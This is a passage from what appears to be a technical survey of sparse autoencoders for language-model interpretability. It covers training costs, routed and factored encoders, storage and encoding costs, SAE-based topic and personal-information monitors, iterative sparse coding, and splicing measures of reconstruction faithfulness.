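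SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, have scaling exponents similar to those for GPT-4. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the error is proportional to the width raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, and it falls faster with width when k, the number of active latents, is higher. The exponent for GPT-4 is −0.13 with 16 active latents and −0.19 with 64, though that fit includes a constant term and the embeddings fit does not.

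Gao and colleagues held k fixed and trained SAEs on several models from the GPT-4 family. The SAEs for larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the width increased.

Many of the extra latents in a wider SAE may go unused. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate once in 10 million tokens, and found that 2% of latents were dead in their narrowest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. The encoder still computes a value for each dead latent at every training step. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Their countermeasures were to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to add a loss term that trains dead latents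 to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss.

He and colleagues found that, on attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less reliably than SAEs with 16,000 latents and the same L0. They suggest that the wider dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces. Undertraining is another possible explanation, since they used the same settings for all their SAEs, whereas Lieberum and colleagues trained wider SAEs on more tokens.

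### Sparse kernels and sharding

The factor of 12 in the cost formula comes from six matrix computations, each taking 2nM operations per token. Only one needs the whole dictionary, because the encoder must calculate a value for every latent to find the largest. The other five involve the decoder and corrections to the weights, and in a TopK SAE they need only the active latents. With 64 of 131,072 latents active, nearly all of the work in those five computations is multiplication by zero.

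Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that skip these multiplications. In principle this cuts the total from 12nM to slightly over 2nM without changing the result. Training time usually falls by less, because GPUs are fastest at large dense multiplications. Mudide and colleagues note that the encoder then becomes the bottleneck. The Switch SAE and KronSAE, described below, reduce the encoder's computation.

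A wide SAE also has to run on several chips. In data sharding, every chip holds a copy of all the weights and processes part of the batch, and then the chips add up their corrections to every weight. For the SAE in the first example, the chips have to exchange 940 million numbers per batch. In model sharding, each chip holds some of the latents and processes the whole batch, so the chips mainly need to add up their partial reconstructions. A batch of 4,096 reconstructions contains 15 million numbers, about 64 times fewer, so Lieberum and colleagues used model sharding for all but their narrowest SAEs. The narrowest SAEs trained so quickly that moving data onto the chips took longer than the training step, so data sharding worked better for them.

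### Dictionaries that span several layers

A cross-layer transcoder takes more computing to train than a separate transcoder for each layer because its latents have extra decoder directions. Suppose a model has L layers with n-dimensional activations, and each layer has M latents. The encoders hold L × nM weights in both cases. In the cross-layer transcoder, latents at the first layer write to all L layers, those at the second to L − 1, and so on, so the decoders hold nM × L(L + 1)/2 weights, compared with L × nM for separate transcoders.

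For the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, the total is about 7 times the weights of 26 separate transcoders. For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, it would be 16 times the weights of 62 separate transcoders. The number of operations grows in the same way if the decoders run densely.

Google DeepMind used sparse kernels to keep the number of operations roughly proportional to the number of layers. These kernels do not reduce the number of weights, so the team split the decoders across many chips. Even so, the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It trained crosscoders for all five models, but on only four layers. Crosscoders are SAEs that reconstruct activations from several layers together. By the same count, a four-layer crosscoder needs 1.75 times the weights of four separate SAEs.

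The team also started the multi-layer dictionaries from the first latents of each layer's SAE rather than from scratch. They had trained these single-layer SAEs with the Matryoshka method, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a useful reconstruction by itself, so the most general latents come first.

Joining the latents from different layers produced many duplicates, because the same feature often appears at several layers. So the team chose latents starting from the earliest layer, and for each one they chose, they ruled out the most similar latents at later layers. They started training with a high target for L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

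Google DeepMind reports that starting a crosscoder from trained single-layer models shortened training, because single-layer models train faster and are easier to run in parallel, but it gives no figure for the saving. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, and the team takes this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations. This is weak evidence, since training may also settle on a nearby solution when a better one is further away.

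### Routed encoders

Templeton and colleagues suggested using the mixture-of-experts design, in which each input uses only part of a network. Mudide and colleagues did this with the Switch SAE, which has several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a small router that sends each activation to one of them. With eight experts and the same total width as an ordinary SAE, each activation is processed by only an eighth of the latents, so training takes about an eighth of the operations. An extra loss term trains the router to use all the experts equally.

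Switch SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small could often reach the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computing. However, they needed more latents to do so, and therefore more storage for their weights.

Switch SAEs perform worse than TopK SAEs of the same width, by an amount that depends on the site. The table compares the two, using Switch SAEs with eight experts. "Loss recovered" is 100% if replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's prediction loss unchanged, and 0% if it raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros.

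| Site | FVU, TopK | FVU, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 1.1% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 15.4% | 19.7% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 21.8% | 26.7% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 3.9% | 4.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Part of the loss comes from duplication. If a feature occurs in activations that go to different experts, each expert needs its own latent for that feature. Between 5% and 10% of latents in the equal-width Switch SAEs had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Mudide and colleagues did not test how the duplication affects later work, but they warn that it could complicate circuit discovery. Someone who switches off one latent for a feature may leave its copies in other experts active.

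They also found that the gap in error at equal width shrank as the SAEs grew. They expect the method to be most useful in very large runs, where each expert could have its own GPU, but this is an extrapolation because the widest comparisons were on GPT-2 small.

### Factored encoders

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which keeps the whole dictionary available for every token but computes each latent's value from a pair of intermediate units. It divides the dictionary into groups called heads. A head with two sets of four intermediate units has 16 latents, one for each pairing of a unit from the first set with a unit from the second. If both units are positive, the latent's value is the square root of their product, so 0.9 and 1.6 give 1.2. Otherwise, the latent stays off.

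The encoder in this example calculates eight values from the activation instead of 16, which halves its main computation. The decoder still has a separate direction for every latent, so the total number of weights falls by only a quarter.

Kurochkin and colleagues tested KronSAE on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. It cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%. It worked less well with JumpReLU than with TopK. At an L0 of 32, explained variance fell from 0.813 to 0.790 with JumpReLU but rose from 0.809 to 0.814 with TopK. A Switch SAE with the factored encoder matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most configurations, so a team could combine the two savings.

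The pairing also affects what the latents can represent, since each one fires only when two broader units are both active. This may suit features that are combinations of simpler ones. In one head, a unit responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Pairing it with a unit for places and regions produced a latent for geographical directions alone. Another pairing produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither unit's description suggested. Kurochkin and colleagues measured less feature absorption than in ordinary TopK SAEs, and automated descriptions generally predicted the latents' activity at least as well as they did for TopK SAEs.

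### Reusing one SAE for another task

The remaining savings come from training fewer SAEs or starting them from better weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites two methods that use the similarity between layers. Group-SAE trains one SAE for a group of layers, and layer-wise transfer learning starts the SAE for one layer from the weights of another. Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. If one SAE served three layers, Gemma 2 9B would need 14 residual-stream SAEs of each kind instead of 42. This would cut the computing to a third if each SAE needed no more tokens. But the shared dictionary would have to cover features from all three layers, so it might need to be wider or have a larger error.

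Matryoshka training offers a similar saving when dictionaries of several widths are needed. Kurochkin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents in which the first 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 also had to work as dictionaries. Training five separate SAEs of these widths would take 1.94 times as many operations as training the widest alone, so the nested version could save almost half the operations, minus those needed for the extra reconstructions.

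Making one SAE serve several sparsity levels is harder. A TopK SAE will run with a different k from the one used in training, but Gao and colleagues found that this can break the usual relation between reconstruction error and the model's prediction loss. Google DeepMind trained a separate SAE for each level. With the original JumpReLU loss, researchers have to try several values of λ to find the one that gives the L0 they want. For Gemma Scope 2, the team made the intended L0 easier to reach by instead penalising the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target.

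Developers make chat models by training a base model further, which gives another chance to reuse work. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the SAEs for the base Gemma 3 models on conversations in which the chat models had written the replies. The team reports faster convergence, but not how many tokens or operations this saved. Earlier work at the company had found that most latents carry over to the chat model and don't need to be trained from scratch.

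He et al. instead trained SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 from scratch, using educational web pages. This requires a full training run, and the SAEs may miss features that arise mainly in conversation. However, an SAE that starts from the base model's dictionary may keep old latents where the chat model has developed new features, so a close match between the two dictionaries alone does not prove that the models represent the same things.

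## Storing and running a finished dictionary

A team trains a dictionary once, but everyone who uses it has to store its weights and run its encoder on new text. For a large model with a wide SAE at every layer, the SAEs take more storage and compute than the model itself.

### How much space the weights take

An SAE with 262,144 latents on Gemma 3 27B has 2.8 billion weights. SAEs of this size for all 62 of the model's layers have 175 billion weights in total, over six times as many as the model. In a 16-bit format, they take up 350 GB, compared with 54 GB for the model.

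The last column of the table gives the operations needed to encode one token, as a share of the operations the model needs to process it.

| SAEs on the residual stream | Weights | Storage at 16 bits | Encoding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 16,384 latents | 0.18 billion | 0.35 GB | 0.3% |
| One layer, 262,144 latents | 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB | 5% |
| Four layers, 262,144 latents | 11 billion | 23 GB | 21% |
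| All 62 layers, 16,384 latents | 11 billion | 22 GB | 20% |
| All 62 layers, 262,144 latents | 175 billion | 350 GB | 324% |

Google DeepMind also released SAEs with a million latents, but only for the residual stream at four layers of each Gemma 3 model. The team generally recommends widths of 65,536 or 262,144 latents in *gemma scope 2 4b it*, its guide to the SAEs for the 4-billion-parameter chat model.

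The easiest weights to remove are those of dead latents. Deleting them from the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would shrink it by about two thirds and leave its output unchanged on nearly all text. But Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, and a latent for a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of meeting that criterion. Deleting dead latents could therefore remove some of the rare features that justified such a wide dictionary.

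Rounding each weight to 8 bits would halve the storage again, but the harm from rounding errors depends on σ. With ReLU, if rounding pushes a latent from 0.01 to zero, the reconstruction changes by 0.01 times the latent's direction. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1.00, an error of 0.02 can turn a latent of 1.01 into zero. Anyone compressing a JumpReLU SAE should therefore check whether the same latents still fire, as well as whether the reconstruction error has changed.

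### How much computing the encoder takes

The encoder does nearly all the computation in a finished SAE, using 2.8 billion operations per token to score 262,144 latents. With 100 latents active, the decoder uses only about 1.1 million. Encoding at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B takes 175 billion operations per token, compared with about 54 billion for the model itself.

The ratio is the same when memory speed is the bottleneck, as it usually is when a model writes one reply at a time. For each new token, the hardware must read the model's 27 billion weights, and the 62 encoders add 87 billion more.

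The extra memory and compute matter little for research on a few layers. One wide SAE adds 5% to the compute needed to run the model, and a researcher can load the SAEs one after another if memory is limited. Tracing a computation through every layer requires all the SAEs, but usually only on short prompts. A monitor that covers all of a model's output would have to run the full set of SAEs on every token, so a practical monitor has to use fewer layers, narrower dictionaries or a small selection of latents.

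Running one SAE can require little extra computation. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes an SAE that removes chosen concepts from an image generator's output. This SAE added 1.89% to the computation needed to generate an image, compared with 2.56% for an earlier method called SAeUron. These figures come from only ten images, so the difference between the two methods may not be meaningful.

### Monitors that use part of a dictionary

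With ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent fires on a given input depends only on its own encoder weights, bias and threshold. A monitor that needs 150 latents can therefore discard the rest of the encoder and the whole decoder. With TopK, the monitor must keep the full encoder, because a latent fires only if its score is among the k highest in the whole dictionary.

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) uses this shortcut in TopicScope, a monitor that labels the topic of each token as Gemma 3 generates it. TopicScope reads ten layers and keeps 150 of the 16,384 latents at each. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this leaves 3.84 million encoder weights, whereas the ten complete SAEs have 839 million weights in total. A classifier with 1.4 to 3.6 million weights then assigns the topic.

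Mallagundla and Patel also trained classifiers directly on the activations, with about the same accuracy. On the same model, these classifiers have 7.6 to 20.7 million weights. They present this larger size as the main argument for using SAEs, but their count for the SAE version leaves out the encoder weights. With the encoder included, the SAE version has 5.2 to 7.4 million weights, and the direct version is 1.3 to 3.5 times as large, depending on the type of classifier. Both versions are very small compared with a model of 4 billion weights.

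The saving also depends on choosing the right latents in advance. On the 4B model, one of Mallagundla and Patel's classifiers scored 87.4% when they kept the latents with the highest total activation, and 96.4% when they used labelled examples to find latents that distinguish the topics. They also tried keeping each token's 150 strongest latents at every layer. This requires the complete encoders, and the classifiers grew to between 14.9 and 42.5 million weights because they needed inputs for about 54,000 different latents.

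The Japanese company Rakuten uses an SAE to find personal information in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. The SAE has 32,768 latents and takes its input from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model only for this purpose. A classifier uses the latents' values without running the decoder.

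Goodfire estimates that classifying messages from SAE features costs a tenth as much as having GPT-5 Mini check them and a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. But the saving comes from using a small model, so classifiers that read the model's activations directly, without an SAE, offer the same saving. The encoder takes about 270 million operations per token, less than 2% of what a full run of Llama 3.1 8B takes. In its tests, Goodfire also split messages into 128-token sections that overlap by 32 tokens, which it describes as typical in production. For long messages, the overlap makes the model process about a third more tokens, which adds far more computation than the SAE does.

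A fine-tuned classifier much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well on this task. Goodfire argues for the larger model because, once it is running, classifiers for other kinds of content add almost no computation. That argument would favour an SAE over direct classifiers only if the SAE's latents made the new classifiers more accurate or easier to check.

### Recording which latents fire

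Researchers often want to save the codes for a large body of text so that they can search them later. Almost every entry in a code is zero, so it is enough to store each active latent's index and value. Here is the cost for Gemma 3 27B with 64 of 262,144 latents active, using 16-bit values and 32-bit indices:

| What is stored | Bytes per token | One billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 10,752 | 10.8 TB |
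| Full code, including zeros | 524,288 | 524 TB |
| 64 index-value pairs | 384 | 384 GB |

The pairs take up 28 times less space than the activation and 1,365 times less than the full code. At 1,792 active latents per token, the pairs would take up as much space as the activation. If the number of active latents varies between tokens, as it does with JumpReLU, the file also needs a one- or two-byte count for each token.

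MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, stored their codes this way for GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast computes a vector of 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points on the globe. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals gave 2.39 billion vectors per layer. One of their SAEs has 4,096 latents, with 32 active per vector. With 16-bit values and indices, its pairs would take up about 306 GB, compared with 2.4 TB for the activations and 20 TB for the full codes. The pairs are only eight times smaller than the activations because the vectors are short.

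The pairs cannot replace the activations for every purpose. The decoder can turn them into the reconstruction, but it cannot recover the part of the activation that the SAE missed. MacMillan and Ouellette add this part back when they alter a latent, so that GraphCast otherwise runs normally. Training a different SAE later also requires the original activations.

Finding every text on which a given latent fires requires a second file, sorted by latent instead of by token. In the example above, the average latent has about 244,000 entries in a billion tokens, and the second file is as large as the first.

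A dashboard, the page that shows people what a latent responds to, needs much less storage. It usually includes the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, its value on each token, how often it fires and which output words it promotes. Twenty examples of 128 tokens each, at six bytes per token, take up about 15 KB per latent. A dictionary of 262,144 latents then needs 4 GB, or 250 GB for all 62 layers. A program can keep a running list of each latent's strongest examples as it reads the text, so it doesn't have to store the complete codes.

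Such a database is especially useful when few people can run the model. For this reason, Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* came with searchable databases of the strongest examples for each latent in its SAEs for DeepSeek R1. The strongest examples alone can mislead, though, because a latent may respond to something broader at lower values. Keeping weaker examples and texts where the latent doesn't fire takes more storage. Rare latents have few examples to collect, since one that fires once in 100 million tokens fires only about ten times in a billion.

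### What a single pass through the encoder misses

An SAE's encoder computes each latent's score separately. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and the activation is 3A + 0.5C, or (3, 0, 0.5). If the encoder uses the directions themselves as weights, the scores are 3 for A, 2.4 for B and 0.5 for C. TopK with k = 2 keeps A and B, although the activation contains only A and C.

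Iterative sparse coding avoids this mistake by computing the code in several steps. One version, matching pursuit, first picks the latent with the highest score, A, and subtracts 3A from the activation. The remainder is (0, 0, 0.5), for which B scores 0 and C scores 0.5. Matching pursuit therefore picks C next, and the code is exact.

Training could correct the encoder in this small case by giving B weights that ignore the first number. But it cannot cancel every overlap when there are many more latents than numbers in the activation. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that if up to K features can be active together, with K at least 2, no encoder of the SAE type can recover the true code for every possible combination. This holds even when the activation has enough numbers to determine the true code.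 The encoder's scores are all weighted sums of the same few numbers, so they cannot vary independently, and σ acts on each score separately.

The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best codes for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. The theorem shows that an SAE's encoder is not expressive enough to handle all sparse codes, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is on the activations a language model produces.

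Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the gap on artificial data with known features. Each activation had 768 numbers and about 60 active features. They trained SAEs, kept the dictionaries fixed, and replaced the encoders' codes with ones found by iterative sparse coding. The table shows how well the learned directions and codes matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

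| SAE | Directions | Encoder's codes | Iterative codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 latents | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK, 3,072 latents | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK, 6,144 latents | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK, 9,216 latents | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Iterative codes helped a great deal with a good dictionary but could not make up for a bad one. So Choi and colleagues also used iterative coding during training, in a method called ConSDL. For each activation, ConSDL starts with a code and improves it in 30 steps. Each step adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small amount from every entry and sets negative entries to zero. Five more steps correct the shrinkage that the subtraction causes before ConSDL updates the dictionary. A separate penalty discourages latents that fire together from having nearly the same direction.

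ConSDL's main benefit is that different training runs produce more similar dictionaries. Choi and colleagues compared it with six kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two image models. Agreement between runs was higher than the SAE average by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for codes, but the gains over the best SAE on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%. Classifiers that used one or five latents did about as well with ConSDL as with the better SAEs, so the greater consistency did not clearly make the latents more useful for classification.

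These are the costs on an H100 GPU for dictionaries of 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, with 128 active:

| Method | Operations to encode a token | Encoding time | Training time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 19 million | 0.14 µs | 0.97 µs |
| TopK SAE | 19 million | 0.37 µs | 1.05 µs |
| Matching pursuit | 4,832 million | 31.06 µs | 7.14 µs |
| ConSDL | 1,302 million | 8.22 µs | 10.45 µs |

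The TopK and ReLU SAEs have the same operation counts, but TopK takes over twice as long to encode a token because it also has to find the largest scores, which the counts exclude. ConSDL takes 22 times as long as TopK to encode a token and ten times as long to train. Matching pursuit is the slowest at encoding because it adds one latent at a time, while ConSDL always takes the same number of steps.

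ConSDL needs about 69 times as many operations as an ordinary encoder. If that ratio held for an SAE with 262,144 latents on Gemma 3 27B, encoding one layer would take 3.6 times as many operations as running the model. Training a collection the size of Gemma Scope would take more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3. Choi and colleagues tested only small models and do not know whether the gains in consistency carry over to models with billions of parameters.

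A larger encoder is a compromise that takes less computation. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE with an extra encoder layer on GPT-2 small. With about 40 of 16,896 latents active, this reduced the unexplained variance from 6.2% to 5.1%, and automated descriptions of its latents were at least as accurate. But the encoder had almost six times as many weights.

Researchers still disagree about whether a better code is also more faithful. O'Neill and colleagues think Bricken and colleagues were too cautious in avoiding stronger encoders, since an activation is already the result of many layers of computation. But the next layer has no such encoder, so a feature that takes 30 steps to find may have no effect there. To settle the question for a particular latent, researchers would have to change it and check whether the model's output changes as expected. They can reduce computation by using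 the ordinary encoder to search a large body of text and iterative coding only on the few passages they want to study closely.

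## What is lost when the reconstruction replaces the activation

An SAE almost never reproduces an activation exactly. Splicing, which replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, shows how much the remaining error affects the model's predictions, so it is the main test of predictive faithfulness. The result depends on the metric, the site in the model and how researchers run the SAE.

### Splicing and its measures

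A splicing test compares the model's next-token probabilities in an ordinary run with those in a spliced run on the same text. In the spliced run, the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x at the chosen site.

Suppose a text begins "The train left for" and the model considers only three next words:

| Next word | Ordinary run | Spliced run | Change in loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
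| Paris | 60% | 30% | +1 bit |
| Lyon | 30% | 60% | −1 bit |
| Nice | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that comes next. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and halving the probability adds one bit. Many papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is 1.44 bits. If the next word is "Nice", the delta loss is zero, even though the splice has reversed the model's ranking of the other two words. If it is "Lyon", the splice improves the prediction. Researchers average delta loss over many tokens, so increases and decreases partly cancel.

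The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities. It weights the change in loss for each possible next word by that word's probability in the ordinary run, which here gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3 bits. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions in the text cannot cancel. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which the same token is ranked first in both runs. It is easy to understand but coarse, because it does not change if the top token's probability falls from 90% to 40% and the token stays in first place.

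Explained variance does not involve the later layers. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation, not whether particular information is still there. One alternative is to train linear readouts on the reconstructions and check whether they can still predict the same things as from the activations. But success would not show that the model can use the information, because its later layers are not retrained on the reconstructions.

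### Loss recovered and its baseline

Many papers report splicing results as "loss recovered", which places the spliced model between the intact model and one with the activation removed:

```
loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_model)
```

Researchers usually remove the activation by setting it to zero, which in the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 nats, the ablated model 12.0 and the spliced model 2.5. Loss recovered is then 95%, although the extra 0.5 nats means the spliced model typically gives the right token 39% less probability. If replacing the activation with its average instead gave a loss of 7.0, the same SAE would score 90%.

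The zero-ablation baseline also makes percentages from different sites hard to compare. Zeroing one attention output removes a single contribution to the residual stream, so it raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream itself. The same delta loss therefore gives a lower percentage at the attention output.

The percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But they found that training a language model to predict text as well as the spliced GPT-4 would take only 10% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4.

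This measure is easier to interpret than a percentage of an arbitrary baseline, but it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for models of the same kind, which outsiders usually don't know. It also matches models only on average loss, so a damaged large model and an intact small one may fail on quite different texts.

### Why errors in the residual stream cost more

Lieberum and colleagues found that the SAEs in Gemma Scope left about the same fraction of variance unexplained for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream.

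They suggest that this is because earlier layers can pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is usually a small part of it. Suppose the variance of the residual stream is 100 and that of one MLP's output is 4. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.2) causes an error of 20 in the residual stream but only 0.8 in the MLP output. When the model adds that output to the stream, the error is less than 1% of the stream's variance. An FVU that is acceptable for an MLP output may therefore be far too high for the residual stream.

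### A bound based on the spliced model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned splicing into a formal test. They ask whether measurements on the spliced model are good enough to guarantee something about the original model's loss. Their bound has three terms:

```
R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δ × η
```

- R(M) is the original model's average loss on all text of a given kind.
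- R(h) is the average loss with reconstructions spliced in, using only latents from a fixed pool.
- ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the ordinary run and a run spliced with the full dictionary.
- η is the probability that the SAE calls on a latent outside the pool.
- Δ is the largest difference that two losses can have.

The pool contains every latent that was active on a separate sample of 2.24 million tokens. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing if the pool has all the latents a text needs, and can change the loss by at most Δ if one is missing. To make Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, so no token has a probability near zero.

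Estimating the three terms on new text and adding a margin for sampling error gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits and the margin is 0.75, which gives a bound of about 7.92 bits. A bound counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

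They also calculate a stricter bound, with a larger margin that allows for every possible pool of the same size. The table shows results for the smallest sample they tried at which this bound was informative. Losses are in bits per token.

| | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sequences | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| Model's own loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
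| Spliced loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Bound | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter bound | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss than going through the SAE. For Llama-3-8B, the direct measurement gives 5.59 bits. The bound obtained through the SAE is useful only as a test of the SAE.

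Results for Llama-3-8B varied widely by layer. With no reconstruction spliced in, the model has a loss of 5.29 bits and scores 63.4% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning on which guessing gives 25%.

| Spliced layer | Same top token | KL divergence | Loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.1 bits | 15.7 bits | 27.3% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 11.1 bits | 15.2 bits | 25.2% |
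| 12 | 14.7% | 7.7 bits | 12.1 bits | 30.6% |
| 16 | 18.1% | 5.9 bits | 10.7 bits | 40.3% |
| 20 | 36.2% | 3.9 bits | 8.7 bits | 44.1% |
| 24 | 46.6% | 3.0 bits | 7.9 bits | 54.1% |
| 28 | 49.6% | 3.1 bits | 7.8 bits | 56.2% |
| 30 | 67.0% | 1.1 bits | 6.2 bits | 58.2% |

For layers 4 to 16, the bound would stay above uniform guessing however much text they tested. Errors at early layers pass through more of the network, which could by itself explain the pattern. To check this, they followed the original activation and its reconstruction through the same small number of subsequent layers and compared the two. The early reconstructions were already worse, and the following layers also amplified their errors more. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the layer made little difference to the basic bound.

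Beating uniform guessing is a very low standard, which a program using only token frequencies would easily meet. The bound is somewhat more demanding because it counts a rise in loss twice, once in R(h) and again in ε. Even so, a spliced Llama-3-8B can pass with a loss up to 5.8 bits above the original's if the pool is complete and the sample is large. With a rise of that size, the right token typically gets about a 57th of its former probability. Layer 16, where the two runs agree on fewer than one token in five, would have passed if its pool had contained all the necessary latents.

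The results also depend on how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the SAEs. To compare the models at equal sparsity, they kept only the 64 largest latents for each token. The SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma were trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, so they had no fixed number of active latents. The SAE for Llama-3-8B was trained with TopK at k = 192. They varied k at layer 30, and the stricter bound became informative there after about 774,000 sequences with k = 16, about 5,000 with k = 64 and about 1,000 with k = 128. They did not report the other layers at k = 192.

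Other work suggests that the middle-layer results in particular are weak evidence about SAEs in general. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained and tested an SAE with k = 64 at layer 16 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Splicing it in raised the loss by 0.13 bits, compared with 5.4 bits at layer 16 in the table above. They used Wikipedia text for both training and testing, which makes the task easier, and the two SAEs differ in other ways. But the gap is fortyfold, so the larger increase is unlikely to come from a general limit on reconstructing that layer.

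### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They call the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter".

One study ran about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B through publicly released SAEs, then fitted a matrix to predict the error vector (the activation minus its reconstruction) from the activation. On activations not used for fitting, this linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in most cases, though less in the first and last few layers.

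Engels and colleagues divide the error into linear error, which a matrix applied to the activation can predict, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. A missing latent would produce linear error. If a dictionary has no direction for the third number in an activation, for example, the error always includes that number, and a matrix that copies it predicts this part of the error perfectly. A latent that has the right direction but switches on only above a threshold would leave some nonlinear error. With a threshold of 1, a true value of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 and a true value of 2 gives no error, so no single multiplier predicts both errors from the true values.

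In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. If this continues at larger widths, a wider dictionary will capture more of the missing features but will never remove the nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Automated descriptions of the latents were also about five percentage points less accurate for the nonlinear error. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn.

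When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear error as noise that doesn't affect the model's output.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and searched for a better code for each activation than the encoder gave, much as in the iterative methods described above. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that some contexts are hard for SAEs in general.

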